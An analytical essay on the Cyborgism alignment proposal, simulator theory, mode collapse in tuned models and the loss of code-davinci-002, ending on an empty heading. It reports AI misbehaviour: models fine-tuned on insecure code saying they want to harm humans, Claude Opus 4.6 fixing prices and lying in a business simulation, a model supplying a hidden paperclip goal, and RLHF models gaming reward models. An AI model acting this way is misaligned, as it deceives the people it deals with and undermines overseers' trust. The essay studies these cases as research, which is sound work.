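# Why Cyborgism preferred base models to tuned assistants

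## The Simulators account and the case against tuning

Cyborgism is a proposal for using language models in AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a pseudonymous researcher called janus published it in the post *Cyborgism* on the forum LessWrong on 10 February 2023. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, coined the word, and several people at Conjecture helped develop the ideas. OpenAI had recently released a plan in which AI systems would do more and more of the alignment research under human supervision. Dupuis and janus wanted nearly the reverse, with a researcher making every decision and using a language model as an extension of their thinking.

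By early 2023 most people knew language models through ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to behave as a helpful assistant. For Cyborgism, Dupuis and janus preferred base models, which only predict text. janus worked almost entirely with two of them, davinci and code-davinci-002, and avoided the versions tuned for instructions or conversation. Part of the reason was practical, because tuned models seemed to offer a narrower range of thought. The other part was safety, and that argument depends on a theory of what a base model is.

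### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. This random choice is called sampling, and it is why one prompt can lead to many different continuations.

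Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. For options with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certainty has 0, and an 80/20 split has 0.72. The temperature setting changes this spread during sampling. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the 80/20 split sharpens to about 94/6, and at T = 2 it flattens to about 67/33.

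Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which developers can turn into an assistant in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a chosen set of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which output people would prefer, and the language model then trains to produce text that the second model scores highly. OpenAI trained its models of the period with different combinations of these steps.

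| Model | Kind | Training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base model (GPT-3) | Next-token prediction only |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model (GPT-3.5) | Next-token prediction only, on text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned, built on code-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that human raters gave top marks |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned (GPT-3.5) | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF |
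| ChatGPT, as released in 2022 | Tuned (GPT-3.5) | Supervised fine-tuning on dialogues, then RLHF |

OpenAI makes the same distinction in its documentation for *davinci-002*, a later replacement for davinci. GPT base models can produce language or code but are not trained to follow instructions, and the company advises most customers to use other models.

### Prediction as simulation

janus had set out the theory in September 2022, in a post called "Simulators". It starts from what training by prediction rewards. Suppose that people follow a certain passage with "yes" 70% of the time and with "no" 30% of the time. On each example the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came. A model that puts 70% on "yes" pays 0.88 bits on average. A model that puts 99% on "yes" pays about 2 bits, because each "no" costs it so much. No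 split does better than 70/30, so training pushes the model to reproduce the spread of what people write.

If raters even slightly prefer "yes", a model gets the highest expected reward by answering "yes" every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which weakens this tendency but does not reverse it.

janus compared a model trained by prediction to the laws of physics. Physics governs a student sitting an exam, yet nobody marks physics down when the student gets a question wrong. In the same way, the model is a rule for moving a text forward, and janus called such a rule a simulator. The characters and processes that appear in the text are simulacra. A wrong answer therefore reveals the limits of the simulacrum that the prompt happened to set up, and another prompt may set up a more capable one.

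This led janus to what the post calls the prediction orthogonality thesis. The older orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If a good enough predictor can also predict agents, then a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any level of competence, up to the limit of its own capability. The thesis assumes, as janus openly stated, that training has produced a predictor and not a system with its own aims that happens to predict well.

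Part of the case for base models is about safety. During its original training, a base model predicts text that people have already written, and its predictions do not change what comes next. An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reason to make the world's text more predictable, to improve itself and to resist being switched off. Training by prediction gives a model no incentive to do any of these things.

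In Simulators, janus rejected the older labels for advanced AI. Writers on AI risk, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had distinguished agents, which pursue a goal, from oracles, which answer questions truthfully, and genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next one. A base model can fill any of these roles if the text calls for it, but its training selects for none of them. Given a question, it may answer, add four more questions, or continue a scene in which a confused character gets the answer wrong.

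"Simulators" gives InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following forerunner of ChatGPT, as an example of the genie role. Following instructions was a small part of what a predictor of human text could do. The post still listed how RLHF would change a simulator as an open question, and janus did not yet argue that tuning destroyed its other abilities.

Critics objected to the word "simulator". A web page might show a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code that is easy to compute and very hard to undo) followed by the input that produced it. The page's author started with the input, but a model reading from left to right sees the hash first and would have to undo it to predict the input. Replaying the author's steps would not help. Much prediction is ordinary problem-solving of this kind. Defenders replied that the simulation is the loop of sampling, with the text as its state and the model as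 the rule that updates it, and that the theory was never about the model's inner workings. That reply works, but it weakens the theory, because the safety argument needs some guarantee about what training has built inside the network, and a description of how text unfolds provides none.

### What tuning changes

In *Cyborgism*, Dupuis and janus answered the open question about RLHF, writing that fine-tuning and RLHF often collapse a simulator's abilities and greatly narrow what a researcher can draw out of it. They appealed to experience, writing that anyone who spent time with both base and tuned models would find that ChatGPT plays one limited character, tends to answer in the same sort of way each time, and hesitates to reason from unlikely premises or take on other roles. janus had described related behaviour in 2022 as mode collapse, a strong bias towards a few outputs where many would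 be reasonable.

Cyborgism opposes training that replaces the simulator with an assistant, but it does not call tuned models useless or object to all further training. A footnote says that goal-directed, robust models will probably stay useful where people deal with them as agents, and that doing without RLHF also has advantages because it widens the range of what researchers can try. The longer-term plans include fine-tuning models on data from people working as cyborgs, and even a personal model for each user.

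It is less clear whether tuning does replace it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the same training differently, and they trace their view in part to janus. In their account, a base model learns to simulate a huge number of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A tuned model would then still be a simulator, but it would play one character far more reliably than the others. All three work at Anthropic, whose business depends on such an assistant, but they present evidence on both sides.

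Some of the evidence that training shapes a model's character comes from emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned models to slip security holes into code that users had asked for, and the models began to say they wanted to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. This makes more sense if training pushes the model towards the sort of character who would write such code than if it teaches separate habits. The same theory explains a remedy that Marks and colleagues describe. When the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour goes away, because writing the code is no longer a sign of bad character.

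By 2026 defenders of simulator theory were arguing on LessWrong that the result had been foreseeable, though none of them had run the experiment first. Their claim deserves some suspicion, because a theory deserves less credit for explaining a surprise afterwards than for predicting it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict the effect. The same paper offers an explanation that doesn't start from characters, which is that a model can learn the narrow bad habit alone, but the general one is a more stable and efficient solution. This explanation may well be compatible with the simulator account.

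Tests outside the chat format bear more directly on Cyborgism's complaint. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, without the markers that normally show where a user's message begins and ends. The model treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and, much as a base model might, wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem. So at least some of what looked lost in ChatGPT may survive in a tuned model, where people who can only use the chat window can't reach it.

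The narrowing does extend beyond the chat format, however. When given a plain document headed as instructions for making anthrax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time. In one version of a subtler experiment, a user tells the model that a coin toss will decide whether it gets a dice problem or a request to help poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, still in the user's turn, so the model only has to predict how the coin lands. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across fifty variants with different tasks and with the sides swapped. Its base model typically stayed near 50%.

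A good predictor of coins should not do this. The result is probably the best support so far for Cyborgism's third premise, that tuning adds goal-directedness and that everything a user gets then passes through the model's preferences. It also rules out the simplest persona account, in which a tuned model is still a pure predictor that has merely learned more about one character. Marks and colleagues accept this, but they are unsure how far the change goes and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. It has no aims of its own, but the Assistant's traits have spread to its other output. At the other end, the network has become an agent that merely acts the Assistant's part. Dupuis and janus would have good reason to fear the second case, while in the first they would mostly have lost some of the model's range.

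Cyborgism also claimed that an AI's preferences were nearly always opaque. That now looks too strong, because researchers have found internal features for traits such as secrecy and sycophancy. These features are active when a model reads about people with those traits, and strengthening them makes the Assistant behave that way. One comparison of base and tuned models found that under 1% of features were new to the tuned version. If the Assistant consists mostly of reused features, people can study those features in ordinary text. However, Marks and colleagues caution that current tools may be better at finding reused features than new ones, in which case the low figure partly reflects the limits of the tools.

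### Who is steering

The fourth premise gives Cyborgism its name. *Cyborgism* describes a cyborg as a system in which human and machine both think but only the human steers. Dupuis and janus compared prompting a simulator to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball follows strict laws and has no goal, but its path becomes harder to predict the further it rolls, so the operator has to intervene often. Their main example of a tool for this was Loom, janus's interface for generating and choosing among branching continuations. An assistant carrying out an instruction adds its own preferences to the operator's.

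Readers almost immediately questioned the unconditional claim that the human does the steering. One commenter, otherwise enthusiastic, called it false because some steering also happens inside the model's contributions. Another thought the basic problem was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person has kept control of the cyborg they are part of. A reply from the authors' side agreed that this question was critical. The post lists the lack of a formal account of agency as a significant risk.

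janus's own theory sharpens the objection. If a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, then a base model can put a scheming character on the page without any tuning at all. Marks and colleagues give an example from a tuned model that points back to the original training data. They started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the words of an AI taking care not to reveal its secret goal, and the model supplied the goal: making paperclips. Nothing in Anthropic's training plausibly rewards an interest in paperclips. The idea is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and the model had read it.

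A weaker version of the premise holds up better: the human is not the only one steering with either kind of model, but competing influences are easier to remove with a base model. Characters in a base model's text are temporary. When one starts to pull the work in its own direction, the operator can cut the passage and continue from an earlier point, and the model has no built-in tendency to bring that character back. Tuning is meant to make one character return in every continuation, and the coin experiment suggests that this character's preferences can return even in text where it doesn't speak.

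### Repairing the weaknesses

The last premise concerns AI development as a whole. *Cyborgism* lists four things that GPT did badly in early 2023. It did not pursue goals reliably. It failed to stay coherent over long documents, partly because each mistake became evidence that more mistakes should follow. It lacked present facts, such as the date, unless the prompt supplied them, and its output varied wildly. Dupuis and janus argued that fixing these faults to build an automated research assistant would also supply the missing pieces of a dangerous autonomous agent, one that might eventually take control of the future away from humans. They argued that building a genie or an oracle instead would not avoid the problem, since both need nearly the same pieces.

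Cyborgism acknowledged that usefulness and agency are hard to separate. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape and the launcher's aim, but only up to a point, because nobody can predict the wind exactly. To improve accuracy further, the engineer has to put a computer on board and let the missile correct its own course. Language models involve the same tradeoff, and each small step toward agency looks reasonable.

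The description of GPT as a poor autonomous worker no longer fits tuned models. Marks and colleagues, writing in February 2026, treat it as routine for coding assistants to search a codebase for what they need to finish a job. They also report a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with rival sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. That takes persistence towards a goal, the first item on the 2023 list, but nobody should want a research assistant to use it this way.

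This supports Cyborgism's warning about agents but weakens its case for working with base models. Developers did supply the missing pieces, and the resulting agents can behave badly, much as Dupuis and janus feared. But a researcher who refuses tuned models in 2026 gives up far more than one did in 2023, when tuned assistants could not be trusted with a long task. Cyborgism's argument is also weaker if, as the persona account holds, the Assistant's ability to pursue goals comes largely from characters that the base model had already learned to simulate. Goal-directedness would then have been less of a missing piece than it seemed, and tuning would have made it dependable.

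Some readers doubted from the start that close human control could keep up. One commenter invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that cannot run in parallel limits how much the whole can speed up. In a cyborg that part is the human, and the commenter would have been very surprised if research sped up by even 50%. Another replied that agents would win in the end, but nobody yet knew how far human-steered work could get first.

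Cyborgism could also contribute to the automation it was meant to avoid. Each time a person chooses one continuation over another, they create a record of human judgement that is well suited to training a model to make the choice alone. Dupuis and janus expected the temptation to use the records this way to be constant. They proposed keeping parts of the work private and restricting access to the tools, and wrote that they had to be ready to shut the project down if the risks grew too great.

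## Steering by choosing among continuations, and the loss of code-davinci-002

Those records would consist of many small decisions. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus described a way of working in which the model writes nearly all the text and the human mostly chooses what to keep. The operator generates several continuations of a text, picks one, follows it a short way and generates again from there. janus called this manual iterative rejection sampling.

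### How the method works

janus kept generating until a continuation was good enough. That took fewer than five attempts on average, but sometimes 100 or more. The next branching point was usually no more than a paragraph further on. janus wrote little by hand, often just a word or the first half of a sentence, and worked these fragments into the model's prose instead of taking turns with it as in a chat.

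Steering works largely because the operator chooses after each short step. If one continuation in ten takes a story where the operator wants at each of ten paragraphs, a model writing all ten in one run would get every paragraph right about once in ten billion runs. An operator who chooses after each paragraph reads about ten candidates at a time, or about 100 paragraphs in all.

Selection can act on anything that differs between continuations. janus used it both to maintain the quality of the writing and to decide what happened. When branches contain different invented facts, picking a branch settles which of them hold from then on. This control is limited, because a choice among eight continuations carries at most three bits of information. janus ran into this limit in practice and reported being able to constrain any feature of the text, but only so many at once.

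janus developed the method while playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was the only public route to GPT-3 janus knew of in the summer of 2020. janus let the model write with few interruptions and noticed that its first attempt was usually far worse than what it could produce with luck. Each retry took 15 seconds, and the game could not keep two versions of a scene. janus saved the alternatives in linked documents, then in a drawing app, and finally built a web app that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The writing improved so much that janus almost believed the game's makers had upgraded the model, though they had not.

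Loom followed once janus had direct access to GPT-3. It generates continuations in batches, saves them as a tree and lets the user jump to any point and branch again. It can also colour the text to show the probability the model assigned to each token. janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest single path had about 300.

janus used the model mainly to explore ideas, and seldom for routine tasks or looking things up. To develop a concept from alignment research, janus would place it in a story, an instruction manual or a comment thread and let the text run on. Other experiments included arguments with simulated researchers and invented comment sections for draft posts.

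### Why variance helps someone who can choose

janus gave two reasons for keeping to base models. The first was that steering by selection depends on randomness. If ten continuations are nearly the same, there is nothing to choose between. The second was that janus's uses mostly fell outside the format that tuned models assume, in which a user asks and an assistant answers. A forum thread with six quarrelling participants doesn't fit that format well.

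Dupuis and janus also made a more general argument about variance. A company with a mass-market product has to worry about its model's worst answers, so it wants every answer to be reliable, but someone who can throw most of the output away cares about the best answers, even if they are rare.

Suppose a reader scores each continuation for quality, and the base model's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while the tuned model's have a higher mean, 6.5, but a standard deviation of only 0.5. The expected score of the best of N continuations is the mean plus the standard deviation times a factor that grows with N. This factor is 0 for one continuation, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

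| Continuations generated | Expected best, base model | Expected best, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 6.13 | 6.78 |
| 4 | 7.06 | 7.01 |
| 10 | 8.08 | 7.27 |
| 100 | 10.02 | 7.75 |

The tuned model is better for anyone who takes the first answer. At four draws the two models are about level, and at ten the base model is clearly ahead. janus averaged fewer than five draws, so with these numbers the base model would have helped mainly where janus generated dozens of continuations. With a smaller difference between the means, or a larger difference between the spreads, the base model would overtake the tuned model in fewer draws.

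The example leaves out reading time. With ten draws, the user reads ten paragraphs to keep one, so a tuned model that gives an acceptable paragraph at once may be the better choice even if its best paragraph is worse than the base model's.

It also assumes that the chooser always recognises the best continuation. If the chooser instead misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, the expected quality of the pick from ten falls to about 7.2 for the base model and 6.7 for the tuned one, and the base model needs five draws to catch up. If the errors are twice as large, it needs 18. The benefit of variance therefore depends on expert judgement, which may be why *Cyborgism* put so much weight on training people to use the tools.

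### Whether it helped

The evidence that the method sped up alignment research is thin. janus said that having GPT-3 in the workflow had not been "massively directly helpful", because the model was still too weak and the research was hard. It could not do much for technical work such as turning ideas into formal statements. janus had also worked with it intensively for only about six months. Dupuis and janus acknowledged that much of the evidence for their approach was anecdotal.

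janus claimed larger indirect benefits. Long hours with GPT-3 had led janus to write in 2020 about why models do better when they reason step by step, two years before this was widely known. The same exploration produced the ideas in "Simulators" and helped janus notice mode collapse. These are real results, but they are discoveries about language models, and they don't show that the method helps with other problems. Nor is it clear how much was due to selecting among continuations and how much to the sheer amount of time janus spent paying close attention to a new kind of system.

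Outsiders could not easily check this. One reader who tried Loom after reading the post found it fun but sometimes frustrating. janus replied that the open-source version was old and hard to use, and that the newer versions were proprietary or closed to the public.

The objection that the human is a bottleneck applies especially to a method that depends on reading. One commenter pointed out that if a model can take over a share p of the work, the whole can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when the share is half and 10 when it is nine tenths. Loom reduces the writing a person has to do but adds a lot of reading, because the model can produce 100 continuations in parallel while the operator has to go through them one by one.

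Selection also leaves part of the steering to the model, since the operator can only pick from what it generates. Loom itself began this way. A character in one of janus's AI Dungeon stories spoke of a "Loom of Time", and when janus pursued the idea in another branch, the model produced an operating manual for such a device. janus had already wanted an interface with branching and believed the manual depended on many earlier choices, but had not planned it, so it is hard to say whether janus or the model was steering. One commenter expected that if a cyborg went wrong, it would look less like a struggle for control than like new goals emerging that neither the human nor the model had before.

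Another reader, who had used the programming tool git to track branches, warned of losing the boundary between one's own thoughts and the generated text so completely that a character's words could hurt. janus recognised the experience and said that seeing many continuations at once had helped, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. That is a modest point in favour of Loom over a chat window, which shows one reply at a time.

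### The withdrawal of code-davinci-002

Less than six weeks after *Cyborgism* appeared, OpenAI announced that it would shut down code-davinci-002, the stronger of janus's two main models, along with three other Codex models. The announcement came on Monday 20 March 2023, and access was to end that Thursday, 23 March. OpenAI still lists that shutdown date in *Deprecations*, its public list of retired models.

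A customer posted OpenAI's email in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI said that Codex had been a free, limited beta since 2021 and that its newest GPT-3.5 models had become good enough at coding to replace it. It told customers to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the default model in ChatGPT.

Janus valued code-davinci-002 for its lack of tuning, but the recommended replacement was a tuned model that developers could reach only through a chat format. Some programmers were unhappy with the replacement too. One user's prompts ran to more than 5,000 tokens, over the new model's limit of 4,096, and another found the new model too specialised for their product.

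The loudest protest came from researchers. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued that scientists need the exact model used in an experiment to check its results. If the experiment fails when repeated on a newer model, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ. The newsletter warned that hundreds of papers would become impossible to reproduce. A search found only 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, although the newsletter had reason to think that count was too low.

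OpenAI partly relented. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model". A company spokesperson pointed out that Codex had only ever been available as a limited beta, but Altman promised continued support for researchers. They had to fill in a form, and OpenAI decided whom to admit. AI Snake Oil complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew who would count as a researcher or how long the "limited period of time" would last.

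The exception for researchers probably explains why later records seem to contradict the March date. The model was still running on 2 June 2023, when OpenAI reported a fifteen-minute *Outage on code-davinci-002*. OpenAI's list of retired models also has a second entry for it, with a shutdown announced on 6 July 2023 and scheduled for 4 January 2024. Microsoft sold the model separately through its Azure cloud service. According to *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, Microsoft stopped accepting new deployments on 6 July 2023 but let existing ones run until 5 July 2024.

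text-davinci-002 had the same final dates on both services, so researchers lost both halves of the most direct comparison between a GPT-3.5 base model and its tuned version.

### What replaced it

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a wider move away from the Completions API, the interface that takes any text and continues it. Its chat interface already accounted for 97% of customers' use of its GPT models, and the company had no plans to release new models publicly through the older one. It argued that a structured chat gave better results and some protection against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take control of the model. It also wanted to make better use of its computing capacity.

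Loom users were losing a type of interface as well as a particular model. Loom needs an interface that can continue a text from any point, and its colouring needs token probabilities, which OpenAI's chat interface did not yet provide. In March, one forum user had guessed that OpenAI wanted to phase out plain completion altogether so it could put more guardrails on its models. The July announcement largely confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out completion, though OpenAI gave other reasons.

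OpenAI did keep a base model on sale. davinci-002 replaced the original davinci and cost $2 per million tokens instead of $20, but it was officially a successor to GPT-3, not GPT-3.5. OpenAI recommends replacing code-davinci-002, a base model, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a tuned model trained in much the same way as text-davinci-003.

After the closure, a LessWrong post, *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, invited AI safety researchers and creative writers to apply to use code-davinci-002 through an intermediary. It recommended using Loom, particularly a version called Loomsidian, and listed davinci-002 and the AI company Cohere's "xlarge" as base models open to everyone. Proxy access let a few people continue the practice, but it depended on the intermediary and on OpenAI.

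janus also got to try a much stronger base model, that of GPT-4, which OpenAI never put on general sale. In notes from November 2023, janus described it as more capable than its predecessors but harder to steer by selection. In *Cyborgism*, janus had expected the skill of steering GPT-3 to carry over to stronger models, on the grounds that the method mostly did not rely on GPT-3's temporary weaknesses. The experience with GPT-4 counts against that expectation, at least in part. It also means that leaving a model untuned is not enough to make it easy to steer.

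davinci-002 lasted until 2026. Microsoft retired it on Azure in January 2025, as its page on *Legacy models* records, and OpenAI set its own shutdown for 28 September 2026. By November it had dropped off OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, and no other GPT base model was on that list.

### Base models open to outsiders in 2026

In its 2023 protest, AI Snake Oil advised researchers to use models they could download, such as BLOOM. By 2026, downloading was the main way for outsiders to get a base model, and the selection was much better than in 2023. The table lists some of the larger or more recent releases.

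| Base model | Developer | Parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Base | Moonshot AI (China) | 1 trillion | July 2025 |
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | Arcee AI (US) | 400 billion | January 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | DeepSeek (China) | 1.6 trillion | April 2026 |
| Ling-3.0-flash-base | Ant Group (China) | 124 billion | August 2026 |
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM (Europe) | 9 billion | December 2026 |

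DeepSeek also offers a smaller base model, V4-Flash-Base, with 284 billion parameters. Both DeepSeek models accept up to a million tokens of context, compared with about 8,000 for code-davinci-002, so they could fit a whole 300-page branch of one of janus's trees. Moonshot AI, however, doesn't put the base model first. Its *Kimi K3*, the much larger successor to *Kimi-K2*, is an agentic model, which is close to the opposite of what Cyborgism recommended.

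The label "base" has also become less reliable. Developers now often mix examples of instructions and good responses into the later stages of pretraining, as VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* explains. A model trained only to predict text may therefore still have learned to behave like an assistant.

Arcee responded by releasing two base versions of the same model. It trained the ordinary one on the full 17 trillion tokens. The other, TrueBase, is a snapshot from 10 trillion tokens, before Arcee added any instruction data, and *Trinity Large* describes it as what many would consider "a true base model". TrueBase is probably the closest match in the table for someone who wants to work as janus did, although it has had less training than the ordinary version.

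Other developers have also begun to publish intermediate stages. Ant released six checkpoints across two sizes of Ling-3.0, covering pretraining and the stage after it, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026). OpenEuroLLM published Prelude's training logs and the data for its main training phase, though the data for the final phase is still to come, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). Researchers can use releases like these to look for the point at which a model starts to sound like an assistant.

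A company cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, so no one can lose these models at three days' notice. But they can be hard to run. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base alone take up about 1.6 terabytes, which requires a cluster of specialised processors. Prelude needs about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single good graphics card, but it is a far smaller model.

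## What "Mysteries of mode collapse" observed, and how it was corrected

Using a base model is worth that trouble only if tuning takes away something the user needs. Much of the early evidence that it does came from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which janus published on 8 November 2022 while working at Conjecture. The post collects observations of text-davinci-002, mostly single experiments shown as screenshots, and compares it with the older davinci. janus took the term "mode collapse" from research on GANs, an earlier kind of generative model with a similar problem.

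### The same answer every time

The simplest experiment used the prompt "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 answered almost identically each time, saying that there was no one answer to this question, while davinci's answers varied widely. When janus asked "Are AIs real?", text-davinci-002 reused nearly the same template. In its answers to the bugs question, text-davinci-002 gave many tokens a probability above 99%. If every token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 99%, the whole sentence comes out word for word in 82% of samples. At 80% per token, that falls to about 1%.

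janus first guessed that OpenAI's tuning examples had included careful, inclusive answers to controversial questions, and that the question about bugs looked enough like one to trigger the same response. A short story made this explanation seem too narrow. janus wanted a greentext, a style of anonymous story from the forum 4chan, told by the lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had supposedly hired through the engineer Blake Lemoine. The narrator kept leaving when the plot had barely begun. When janus branched from a slightly later point, the narrator still left, and the main thing that varied was whether the Google employee felt disappointed, relieved or, in one case, crestfallen. OpenAI is unlikely to have tuned the model on many stories like this, so janus concluded that the collapse had spread well beyond the kinds of text used in tuning.

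janus also asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Small changes to the wording usually left the favourite in place. A completely different prompt often produced a new one, usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of anywhere from about 10% to 70%. An even spread would give each number about 1%. Scott Alexander's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022) had described the same habit in September. With the prompt shown there, the tuned model gave 63 a probability of 36%, and when it didn't choose 63 it usually chose 66.

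People are poor at inventing random numbers, so a model that predicts what a person would say should be biased too. To get around this, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. On these prompts, text-davinci-002 preferred the highest number. A reader who repeated the test with a six-sided die found that the model gave 6 a probability of more than 73%, compared with about 17% for a fair die.

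### Endings that return

Edits often had no lasting effect, which was more worrying for someone who steers by editing and branching. janus took an answer to a variant of the bugs question at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token. The answer ended by leaving individuals to decide whether they believed in bugs. janus changed one word in the opening sentence and had the model continue from there. The new text fitted the change but closed with the same thought, slightly reworded. In another test, janus edited the answer to say that some people believe in bugs because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model continued from this too, and its final sentence matched the original exactly. Of several further attempts, only the last led to the conclusion that bugs are probably real, and even there the model still assigned high probabilities to its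 tokens.

janus called such an ending an attractor. The text departs from its usual course for as long as the edit requires, then comes back. janus had not found similar attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures. That is one experienced user's report, with no count of how many attempts it rests on, so it is weaker evidence than a measured comparison would be. If it is right, though, cutting a bad passage and branching again may not get rid of it.

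This behaviour looked to janus more like a goal-directed agent's than a simulator's, though janus did not yet know how to interpret the resemblance. By itself it is weak evidence of agency, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the same place after a push.

### More than a low temperature

Several people suggested to janus that tuning had simply lowered the model's effective temperature. If so, raising the sampling temperature would undo the effect. Sampling at temperature T replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T), so T = 2 would exactly reverse a tuning effect equivalent to halving the temperature.

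janus tried this with the bugs question. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon broke down into word salad, but until the first nonsensical word it still followed the usual template. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the model gives one favoured token a probability of 0.9899 and ten other reasonable tokens 0.001 each, while 50,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.0001.

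| Temperature | Favoured token | Ten reasonable tokens together | All nonsense tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.99% | 1.00% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 90.6% | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| 1.9 | 38.6% | 10.2% | 51.2% |

Each nonsense token remains very unlikely, but there are so many that together they become more likely than the reasonable ones. In this example, the combined probability of the ten reasonable tokens never exceeds about 11% at any temperature. At temperature 1.9, the chance of completing five such steps without nonsense is below 3%.

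The random numbers are a second piece of evidence against the temperature explanation, and probably the post's best, because they don't depend on anyone's impression of the writing. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens, because raising every probability to the same power keeps them in the same order. Yet text-davinci-002 ranked 97 first where davinci had ranked 42 first, and the rest of its ranking seemed unrelated to davinci's.

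janus also considered removing any extremely likely token and rescaling the others. The list of likely words usually still contained sensible alternatives, even where tuning had pushed their probabilities close to zero, so the information was not entirely lost. But some tokens ought to be nearly certain, such as the second half of a word that the model has already begun. A program would have to know which certainties were justified, and that requires a good deal of the knowledge that the language model itself supplies.

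One commenter thought janus had made too much of the spread to new kinds of text. The commenter argued that tuning mostly teaches a model to stick to its most likely answer, which is usually reasonable, and that such a general habit would carry over to unfamiliar prompts anyway. The commenter also pointed out that users often want certainty about wording. If a model assigns a statement an 80% chance of being true, it should answer "probably" every time instead of "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest. This is a good defence of tuning for an assistant, but a weak one for a writer who wants ten different continuations of a story.

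### Where the collapse did not appear

Some prompts still produced varied text from text-davinci-002. Questions and instructions were very likely to cause collapse, as were texts that gave the model a chance to repeat something. In one case it copied a summary from its prompt almost word for word, while davinci showed no tendency to do this. These patterns didn't predict every case, since the lawyer's story was neither an instruction nor a repetition.

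The clearest exception was a prompt that looked like a session with a Python interpreter. When text-davinci-002 predicted the interpreter's random number, its distribution was flatter than davinci's, though less flat than code-davinci-002's. Putting the same code inside a chat made the result much worse. One commenter suggested that an interpreter behaves the same way whoever is using it, so training a model to speak as one character should not change its predictions about Python. This fits the persona account of tuning fairly well.

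Examples in the prompt could also help. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3 to describe the shapes of letters and got nonsense that repeated the same few phrases about rectangles and lines. janus recognised the style of text-davinci-002 and wrote a prompt with several good descriptions, each using a different approach. The model then described letters fairly accurately. At least in this case, it still had the knowledge but didn't show it when asked in the usual way.

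### Two cases of excessive RLHF

janus included two older cases from OpenAI in which researchers had trained a model too hard against a reward model, until it produced text that scored well and served no one. The first came from a project on summarising posts from the website Reddit. The overtrained model wrote every summary to the same template, with pleas such as "pls halp" and recurring misspellings, among them "postponees" and "thoghtwise".

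The second was an anecdote janus got from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had rewarded a GPT model for positive sentiment, and it apparently learned that nothing was more positive than a wedding party. Whatever the prompt, its text ended up at a wedding party. The story usually got there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The tests used only prompts from fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated the behaviour further.

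text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, whereas this model had one for everything. janus suspected that separate attractors might merge as training against a reward continued. There is a simpler explanation, which a commenter offered. A score for cheerfulness takes no account of what the user asked for, so the same scene can win every time, while a model that has to answer the request needs different text for different requests.

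Both cases show that RLHF can cause collapse when developers push it too far, but they give little evidence about its effects at the levels used in products that people find useful.

### The correction

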